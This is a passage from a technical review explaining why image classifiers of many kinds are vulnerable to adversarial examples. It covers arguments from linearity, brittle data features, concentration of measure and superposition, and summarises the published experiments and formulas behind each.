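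### A limit on linear classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues blame a lack of flexibility rather than linearity itself. In their example, each image has d pixels and contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier cannot detect the orientation of a line that may appear in any row or column. It can still separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, but then a change of length a√d flips the label, and a can be arbitrarily small.

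A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can do better. For 2 × 2 images with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, take

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

This equals 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the value of a. Flipping this classifier's label takes a change of length 0.71, which visibly alters the line. When a = 0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough to flip the linear classifier's label. Both classifiers label every unaltered image correctly.

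The general limit for linear classifiers follows from a short calculation. The distance from an image to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. If the classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common, the average distance is

w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (2‖w‖₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two classes. No choice of w can make this larger than half the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. When the averages lie close together, as they do for objects that appear in many positions and poses, every accurate linear classifier is therefore easy to fool. Errors loosen the limit. With b = 0, it becomes

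average distance ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2MR

where R is the error rate and M is the largest length an image can have.

Fawzi and colleagues compared several SVMs on the 4s and 5s and on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars. The table gives the average length of the smallest change they found that flips the label. For comparison, the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

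| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: smallest change | Photographs: test error | Photographs: smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The more flexible SVMs were more accurate on both the digits and the photographs. They were also harder to fool on the digits, but hardly any harder on the photographs. The search for the smallest change was approximate, so the nonlinear SVMs may be easier to fool than they appear.

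The theorem only partly explains this table. An error-free linear classifier could average at most 0.14 on the digits and 0.06 on the photographs. But the linear SVM misclassified 14.5% of its training photographs, and with M = 1 this raises the limit to about 0.35, nearly the full distance between the classes. The measured 0.04 is far below that limit, so the theorem does not explain why it is so low. For quadratic classifiers, a similar limit depends on how the average products of pairs of pixels differ between the classes. Even without errors, this limit is 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, which is too high to be informative. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest that better training might make quadratic classifiers more robust.

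### Why attacks transfer

If a score is nearly linear, the direction of a change matters more than the exact point where it ends. Any direction with a positive component along the loss gradient will raise the loss, so an attack doesn't have to be precise to work on a second classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the second classifier should have a similar gradient because networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

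They tested this by computing adversarial examples on a maxout network and giving the ones that fooled it to two simpler classifiers. Softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of them, and an RBF network did so for 16.0%. Among only the images that the simpler classifier also got wrong, the agreement was 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network. These figures imply that softmax regression got about 65% of the images wrong and the RBF network about 29%.

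The hypothesis predicts the higher agreement with the linear classifier. But the RBF network, which is not linear, also agreed with the maxout network far more often than the one time in nine expected if wrong labels were spread evenly. It matched softmax regression's label 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude from this that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Both results could equally arise because some digits are easier to mistake for each other, whatever the classifier.

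Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the idea into a formula. Biggio and Roli were among the authors, so the group behind the explanation from missing data also produced the most useful account of transfer based on linearity. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and ĝ for the surrogate's. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, a change δ raises it by

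δ·g

The attacker doesn't know g, and so maximises δ·ĝ instead. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

δ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂

Putting this step into the first expression gives the increase in the target's loss:

ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε × R × S

Here S = ‖g‖₂ is the size of the target's input gradient, and R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

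An attacker who knows the target has R = 1 and raises the loss by εS. If the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, R is 0.5 and the attacker needs twice the budget for the same effect. At 90 degrees the attack does nothing, and beyond that it lowers the loss. Even a modest alignment is much better than chance, because two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/28, the same factor by which random signs fell short of chosen ones.

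Under an ℓ∞ budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. If they are correct on the pixels that make up 75% of ‖g‖₁ and wrong on the rest, the attack keeps 75% − 25% = 50% of its full effect.

The third factor, which is not in the formula, is how much the surrogate's loss depends on its particular training set. An attack raises the surrogate's loss, and some of the peaks it finds may exist only because of the images in that set. Demontis and colleagues therefore measure V, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when they retrain it on fresh samples from the same source. If two such surrogates give losses of 1.9 and 2.1, the variance is 0.01, and a high loss on one is a good sign of a high loss on the other. If they give 0 and 4, the average is still 2, but the variance is 4 and the attack may have found a peak that the target lacks. Simpler or more strongly regularised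 surrogates tend to vary less. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) develops a related bound, in which transfer improves with gradient similarity, and studies how gradient similarity interacts with the surrogate's smoothness.

S and V are only comparable between classifiers trained with the same learning algorithm. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights and constant by ten changes no label and makes no attack easier. But the loss in this analysis is the score with its sign reversed, so S becomes ten times as large and V a hundred times as large. Rescaling doesn't affect the condition that Vilucchio and colleagues give for an attack, because it multiplies both sides equally. S measures how steeply the score falls, but not how far it has to fall before the label changes. In the experiments, a logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest classifier to fool. R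 is a cosine and has no scale, so an attacker can use it to compare surrogates of different kinds.

### Classifiers without a gradient

The formula cannot explain any attack that succeeds against a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour vote. The scores of these classifiers are flat almost everywhere, so S is zero and the formula predicts no increase in loss, whichever surrogate the attacker chooses.

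Demontis and colleagues reply that an attacker can compute the attack on a smooth surrogate and apply it to the tree. But this explains only why the attack works on the surrogate. Whether it also works on the tree depends on where the tree's thresholds lie, and a slope at the starting image gives no information about a jump some distance away.

Nearest neighbours fit the linear view better than their flat votes suggest. With k = 1, the label depends on whether the image x is closer to a stored image p of one class or a stored image q of another, and

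‖x − p‖² − ‖x − q‖² = 2(q − p)·x + ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

The right side is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Between any two stored images, the method is therefore a linear classifier with weights 2(q − p), and small changes add up as they do in logistic regression. An attacker who uses the distances instead of the votes can follow a gradient. A tree that tests one pixel at a time computes no such sum, so any explanation of its weakness has to start from its thresholds.

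## View three: the cause lies in the data, whatever the algorithm

If trees and logistic regression share a weakness, its cause must lie outside the scoring formula, and the data is the obvious place to look. Researchers have made two separate arguments for this view. The first is that images contain patterns that predict the label but change easily, so every accurate learner comes to depend on them. The second, geometric argument is that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a classifier that makes any errors at all may misclassify a point close to nearly every image.

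### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose each input has 10,000 weak features. Each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. A single feature gives the right label only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.04 towards the other class, the mean ends up two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

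The shifts add up as they do in any weighted sum. Equal weights are still the best way to combine these features, and a learner with unlimited data would learn them, so the problem does not come from a poor choice of weights.

Each input also has one reliable feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. A shift of 0.04 does nothing to it. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. One that combines it with the weak features in the best way reaches 99.2% on unaltered inputs, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that the extra accuracy has a price for every classifier, whatever its type. If the error rate without an attack is δ and the reliable feature is right with probability p, the accuracy under attack is at most

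δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy keeps at most 19% under attack.

The proof relies on inputs whose reliable and weak features indicate different classes. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the wrong class, while the reliable feature usually still indicates the right one. The same kind of conflict occurs in the 5% of unaltered inputs where the reliable feature is wrong, but there the weak features indicate the right class. A classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of these unaltered inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of them. Under attack, the same behavior leads it to choose the wrong class.

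Ordinary training makes a linear SVM rely on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if these features are twice as strong as in the example, the SVM gets more than 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and less than 1% under attack. Training the same SVM against the attacker makes it rely on the reliable feature instead. A small decision tree would probably do so without any special training, because it can test only a few features and no single weak feature helps much. It would be robust, but its accuracy would stay near 95%. The theorem therefore covers every algorithm, but it implies vulnerability only for those that successfully combine the weak features.

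Real digits show some of the same pattern. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while one trained to resist attacks gave them none. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels back made it more accurate but less robust. However, some of those weak correlations may be accidents of a limited training set rather than properties of handwriting that every learner must find.

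### Learning from wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to show that the effect in the artificial dataset also occurs with photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed to each image. They call a useful feature that fails the second test non-robust, or brittle. Each weak feature in the example above is brittle, because its average is 0.02 before the attack and −0.02 after it.

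In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network and its training photographs. For each photograph, they picked a target class, made a small change that caused the network to classify the photograph as that class, and replaced the true label with the target. For example, they might change a picture of a dog imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a cat, then add it to the new training set labeled "cat". To a person, nearly every label in this set is wrong. They trained a new network on the set from scratch and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

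They did this in two versions. In one, they chose the targets at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled "cat". The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of the photograph collection ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
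| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed labels are the harder test, because a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call every test dog a cat and score about zero. The network scored 43.7%, so the tiny changes must have carried information about what cats look like in photographs. With random targets, part of the accuracy may come from robust information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that the changes leak a small amount of it.

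They also used a robustly trained network to build a new training set. For each original training image, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to both in much the same way, then gave the altered photograph the training image's label. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy both on unaltered images and under attack. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the pictures.

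*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiment and again got good test accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. The result is therefore well supported, but it doesn't apply to every attack. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that these do not exploit brittle features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

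*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) reports that the new network's score also changes with how long the source network was trained. The patterns in the altered images therefore depend on the source network and its stage of training, not on the photographs alone.

The evidence has a larger gap for classical classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues used only neural networks in their experiments, both to produce the altered images and to learn from them. An SVM or a forest trained on the same mislabelled photographs might learn much less. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites work from 2023 arguing that, even among neural networks, the patterns are useful only to those trained on labelled examples.

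### Do different classifiers pick up the same patterns?

If brittle features belong to the data, two classifiers trained on the same task should learn many of the same ones, and an attack that alters those features should work on both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the photographs with fixed wrong labels, which they had made with a network called ResNet-50. When the same designs were given ordinary training instead, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from these photographs. The theory predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons.

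Another test is to attack the inside of a classifier instead of its input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider a model that first turns the image x into a list of internal values φ(x) and then takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second model can compute exactly the same function with scrambled internal values, Q⁻¹φ(x), if its weights are Qᵀw, because the two scramblings cancel. Any change to the pixels then affects both models identically. But a change δ added directly to the internal values moves the first model's score by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first model, the effect on the second is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it. Its typical size is only 1/√H of the effect on the first model, where H is the number of internal values, or about 4% when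 H is 512.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting points. They looked for a single change that would push 20 images of one class into another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the attacker had not used. Changes to the internal values mostly failed on those networks, with some success only at the first layer, where the networks had presumably diverged least.

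These networks therefore share the function from pixels to labels, but not the way they compute it. That fits a cause in the data, since networks are trained to reproduce the data. But the proof assumes that the two functions are identical, which guarantees transfer, and the ten networks had the same design as well as the same data. The budgets were also large, starting at 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the 8/255 that is common for CIFAR-10.

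The evidence for shared patterns gets weaker when researchers vary the design. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared where different networks were sensitive to attack. The similarity was near zero among ordinary networks, and attacks transferred poorly, but among networks trained to resist attacks it was consistently positive, even across designs, and attacks transferred better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that attacks computed on robust networks transfer well. It attributes this to robust networks relying on visible parts of objects, while ordinary ones rely on narrow cues specific to the model.

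This is hard for the theory of brittle features to explain, because robust training is supposed to remove the patterns that make attacks transfer, yet it made networks more alike in their weaknesses. The experiment with wrong labels could still be valid. It shows that a network will learn another network's brittle patterns when nothing else in the images predicts the label. But the network might not have learned the same patterns from ordinary photographs, which may contain far more of them than any one network needs.

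Design and data both seem to matter in practice. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that which mattered more depended on the attack. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the two detectors shared a basic network design, and for another, on whether they shared pretraining and training data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) place the cause inside the network rather than in the data. A network can store more features than it has internal units by letting the features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features a little, and the overlaps add up to a large false signal in a feature that matters to the classification. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were generally more vulnerable,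 and training against attacks reduced the overlap. On this account, a network can learn from wrongly labelled images because the adversarial changes to those images contain jumbled pieces of useful features.

The data partly determine which features overlap in a network's hidden units. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks transferred between separately trained models 98% of the time when all the features in the data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were independent. Superposition may well explain part of what happens in networks, but it cannot be the common cause, because linear classifiers on raw pixels and decision trees have no hidden units in which features could overlap.

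### An error near every image

The geometric argument makes no assumption about what a classifier learns. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds a sizable share of the points lies close to almost all the other points, a property called concentration of measure. If a classifier misclassifies the inputs in such a region, almost every input is close to a misclassified one.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version of this for images whose n pixels run from 0 to 1. It makes two assumptions. The classifier must give the class in question no more than half of the space of possible images, which at least nine of ten classes always satisfy. The images of that class must also be spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds some number U. Completely random images have U = 1, and anything more structured has a larger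 U. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

(The published statement has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.)

A 28 × 28 image has n = 784 pixels. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.043/6.28, or 0.007, so at least 99.3% of the images are misclassified or within reach of an attack. A change of length 1 is small compared with the typical distance between two random images, which is 11.4. Spread evenly, it alters each pixel by 1/28, or 0.036. Because n does not appear in the formula, the same U and ε give the same bound for larger images, where the change to each pixel is smaller. In a 200 × 200 image, it is only 0.005. The bound applies equally to a tree, an SVM and a network.

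But random images look like television static. Suppose instead that the images of a class fill a smaller cube, where each pixel varies over only half its range. The class then occupies 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, and U is 2⁷⁸⁴. Even this modest amount of structure leaves the theorem without a useful bound, because the formula gives a probability above zero only once ε passes about 13, more than twice the typical distance of 5.7 between two images of that class.

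*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection in geometric terms. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images may all lie near the middle, in which case the argument does not apply to them.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid this problem by assuming that images come from a generator. It draws a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them smoothly into a picture, never stretching distances by more than a factor L. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures with a differently labelled one within a distance η is at least

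1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. The images in such a collection can be highly structured, because only the random numbers they are generated from need to be spread out.

The same assumption gives a theorem about transfer. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the pictures, and no class's share comes too close to half. Then, for at least the share of pictures given above minus 2δ, some change of length η fools both classifiers. If they disagree on 5% of pictures, that is 73% at η = 2L. The proof doesn't depend on the type of classifier, so it covers a forest and a network as well as two networks. But it shows only that a shared change exists, and an attacker who computes a change on one classifier may find one that fools only that classifier.

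### How concentrated are real images?

The generator assumption has not yet yielded a limit close to the robustness of real classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for at least a quarter of the pictures, a change of 10% of the picture's length as a vector must be enough to fool any classifier. An ordinary network was fooled by a change of 0.02%, and one trained to resist attacks by a change of 0.2%, so the theorem allows for a classifier 50 to 500 times as robust. Its estimate of the generator's smoothness may be too cautious. A better estimate would narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that it would close it.

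Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the space real classes fill. They made at least 30,000 varied copies of the photographs in each class by flipping, rotating and cropping them, and calculated the volume of a box around all the copies. In a set of seed photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had the same volume as a cube in which each colour value varies over 45% of its range. At 96 × 96, the figure was 5%. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a meaningful result for the smaller pictures only if an attacker changes the values by about half their full range. The attacks that worked in their experiments typically changed them by 1% or less.

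This means that these attacks succeed in conditions where no prediction follows from the theorem. It does not prove that robust classifiers exist, because the classes would also have to lie far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally impossible to check for real images. A dataset's structure may still affect how hard it is to defend. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, so that both had about 3,100 values per image. CIFAR-10 was far easier to attack, even when classifiers were trained against attacks, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to its more varied images.

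Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested this view most directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). For a given error rate, they looked for the error region (the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong) that would leave the fewest images within an attack's reach. For ℓ∞ budgets, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of images and placed the error region outside them. They then counted the test images in that region and those within ε of it. The table compares these regions with networks built to resist attacks.

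| Images and budget | Network: error without attack | Network: error under attack | Region: error without attack | Region: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the network does nearly as well as the best region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found, so concentration might explain most of its remaining weakness. On CIFAR-10, the attack adds 40 percentage points to the network's error but only 15 to the region's. With the ℓ2 budget on MNIST, it adds 19 points to the network's error and 1 to the region's. The search may have missed better regions, so the unavoidable damage may be even smaller.

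These networks are also unusually robust. The ordinary maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 89.4% of digits wrong at a budget of 0.25, while the error region reaches only about 8% at 0.3. Concentration is therefore much too weak to explain why ordinary classifiers are so easy to fool.

One can object that nobody knows how to train a classifier with such a well-placed error region, confined to unusual images far from the dense clusters. Real classifiers also err on images that are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) accounts for this by requiring the error region to contain images with uncertain labels. An added requirement can only raise the lowest possible error under attack, so it moves the estimate closer to what real networks achieve. But it also makes the estimate depend on how classifiers actually err, which may well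 differ between an SVM, a forest and a network.

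## View four: the weakness belongs to particular designs

If a classifier's weakness comes from how it is built, some classical methods should escape it, because they work quite differently from a neural network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made the subject famous, presented adversarial examples as a peculiarity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues noted that kernel methods, such as the RBF SVM, assume smoothness, meaning that an image very close to a training image should get the same label. They concluded that deep networks lack this smoothness. Most people had taken it for granted in deep networks, which are supposed to generalise further, for instance to an object seen from an angle that no training picture shows.

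Szegedy and colleagues also suggested that the weakness might start with the way a network's layers stretch the difference between two images. The stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, the two together can make it up to six times as large. A single weighted sum has no layers to compound in this way. The team calculated these limits for a large photograph classifier, but noted that a high limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

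### The linear classifiers in the same experiment

Despite the paper's title, its MNIST experiments included three linear classifiers, all softmax regressions that differed only in how heavily training penalised large weights. For each image, the attack looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. The table gives the average change needed to make a classifier wrong on every training image, measured as the root mean square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

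| Classifier | Test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, penalty 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, penalty 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, penalty 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear classifier with the lightest penalty was about as easy to fool as the two ordinary networks, so depth is not necessary for the effect, at least on digits. The comparison is imperfect because the linear classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered digits, and a small change is enough to make it misclassify an image it barely gets right. Also, the search for the smallest change that fools a classifier is exact only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as it is for a linear classifier. The search is approximate for the networks,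 so smaller changes may exist.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each classifier on the images they had made for the others. The lightly penalised linear classifier misclassified 28.9% of the images made for the 100-unit network, compared with 5.0% of images with random noise nearly twice as large as the adversarial changes. The network misclassified only 2% of the images made for that linear classifier. The first result counts against the view that the weakness is peculiar to networks, while the second is consistent with it.

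### Responding only near the training examples

A linear classifier keeps extrapolating however far an input is from the training images, so its failure doesn't show whether a more local design would do better. The score of an RBF SVM approaches a constant as an input moves away from those images, so it should at least become less confident, as the RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked did. Fawzi and colleagues also found that SVMs with a narrower kernel were harder to fool, though mainly on digits.

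The weak point is that an attacker doesn't have to move away from every stored image. For example, an SVM might have just two stored images, a 3 and a 7, with equal weights, no constant term and γ = 0.1. The stored images are a distance of 7 apart, and a new image is a distance of 5 from the stored 3 and 6 from the stored 7. The attacker moves the new image a distance of 1 in the direction from the stored 3 to the stored 7.

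| | Similarity to the 3 | Similarity to the 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.082 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| After | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.101 |

The label changes from 3 to 7, but the image is nearly as close to the training data as before, so a rule that rejects inputs with low total similarity is unlikely to reject it. A change of length 1 is also faint when spread over a digit's 784 pixels. Locality therefore protects an image only if the stored images of other classes are much farther away than those of its own class.

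The locality argument fails if an attacker who targets a local classifier directly can make it give wrong labels with high confidence by changing images slightly. Low-confidence errors would not refute the argument, because a user could discard them.

### Counting edges in coarse bins

HOG features replace the pixels with rough counts of edge directions, which might discard an attacker's fine adjustments before they reach the classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) test this possibility, which they call an information bottleneck. They enlarge each CIFAR-10 picture to 64 × 64 pixels, convert it to grey and divide it into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Their basic setting sorts the edges in each cell into six directions, which reduces 4,096 pixel values to 384 numbers.

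A pixel on a strong edge illustrates why this could work. If its left and right neighbours differ by 0.5 in brightness and its upper and lower neighbours by 0.1, the direction of steepest change is 11 degrees from horizontal. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the attacker can alter each difference by at most 0.063, which turns the direction to 20 degrees at most. HOG usually treats opposite directions as the same, so six bins cover 180 degrees at 30 degrees each, and the edge stays in its bin.

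Blank areas are less safe than strong edges because HOG weights each pixel's vote by the strength of the edge there, and many weak votes can add up. If an attacker paints faint vertical stripes two pixels wide across a blank cell, each of the 64 pixels can contribute 0.063 to the same bin, for a total of about 4. A real vertical edge with a contrast of 0.25 contributes the same amount, because it registers on two columns of eight pixels (16 × 0.25 = 4). Coarse bins therefore block small changes to strong edges but not coordinated changes to blank areas, where the linear argument applies again.

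An attack designed without regard to HOG would refute the argument if it lowered the accuracy of HOG classifiers far more than random noise of the same size. If that attack failed, the argument would still need a harder test, because the attacker might have added the wrong pattern. Only an attack designed to change the edge counts can show whether the bins block every attack.

### No gradient to follow

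Gradient attacks cannot start on decision trees and nearest-neighbour votes, because their scores are flat, and this makes them seem safe. A flat score does not show where the nearest mistake lies, but that mistake may still be very close. The neural network that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 looked robust only until the attack had another gradient to follow.

A tree's design does offer a better argument. A tree that is ten tests deep checks at most ten of an MNIST image's 784 pixels on the way to a leaf, so changes to the other 774 or more have no effect. To change the label, an attacker has to push at least one of the tested pixels across its threshold. If that pixel is blank, the attacker has to change it by half its range when the threshold is 0.5, but an invisible change is enough if training happened to put the threshold at 0.01.

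Hsain and colleagues cite work by Hayes and Danezis, who fooled random forests, SVMs and nearest neighbours with an attack that used only the classifiers' output scores. A classifier is therefore not safe just because it has no gradient. A gradient-free attack would refute the stronger claim that such classifiers are hard to fool only if it succeeded with changes about as small as those that fool an SVM or a network.

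### Too many features in too few dimensions

The most recent argument from design concerns superposition, the overlap between features that a network packs into too few units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected this overlap with adversarial examples. Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ in an image and that the network represents it by a direction vᵢ of length 1. When a later part of the network reads feature j, it gets

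aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Ordinary images activate only a few features at a time, so the sum stays small and the network can learn to subtract it. Say that feature j overlaps 100 others by 0.1 each. Three of them at full strength add 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.05 adds 0.5. This is again the addition of many small effects, but it happens among the network's internal features rather than among the pixels.

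*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition developed in small networks with known features. The 2022 paper was cautious about what this meant in practice and acknowledged that other compelling theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. Gorton and Lewis went further, proposing that superposition may be the primary cause.

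Their toy networks support a causal link, but the arrangement of the overlaps between features seems to matter as well as the amount. Vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs, and networks trained against attacks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted.

For evidence from a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained against attacks of different sizes. Because the true features of such a network are unknown, they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few of many learned patterns. The autoencoders did this better for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They also found that in the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many patterns as unaltered images, though FGSM images activated only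 2% more. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 to test whether robustness would change too. Shi and colleagues add that other differences between the networks might explain why the autoencoders worked better on the robust ones.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got mixed results. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's patterns. If superposition causes vulnerability, training against attacks should reduce this number. It fell in small networks and on harder tasks, by up to 60% with ten classes. But with two classes it as much as doubled, and in the deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 it rose up to fourfold. Both groups rely on indirect measures, so their results may conflict because of the measures rather than the networks.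 Either way, networks can apparently become more robust without storing fewer features.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to the brittle features of the previous section. He trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training against attacks made them drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length. By my calculation from the published settings, that budget was at least four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so keeping those features would have helped little.

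Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a retitled version of the study whose transfer rates appeared in the previous section. Each artificial input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a small number of internal units. Because the right answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, an attack counts only if it fools the network without changing the right answer. With as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

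Real images gave a different result. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a layer of two to ten units inserted just before the output. Widening this layer from two units to ten cut the average overlap between the class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy rose from 58% to 89% on unaltered images, but only from 11.5% to 13.8% under a small attack of 2/255. The overlap did shape the attacks, since it predicted which other classes' scores a perturbation would disturb, but removing most of it hardly made the networks safer. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, however. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

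### What superposition implies for a linear SVM

A linear SVM on raw pixels has no hidden units in which features could overlap, so superposition gives no reason to expect it to be vulnerable. The formula for the best attack makes the same point. For a network that turns pixels into internal values with a matrix E and then scores class a with weights wₐ, Shi and colleagues give the best ℓ2 attack from class b to class a as a step in the direction

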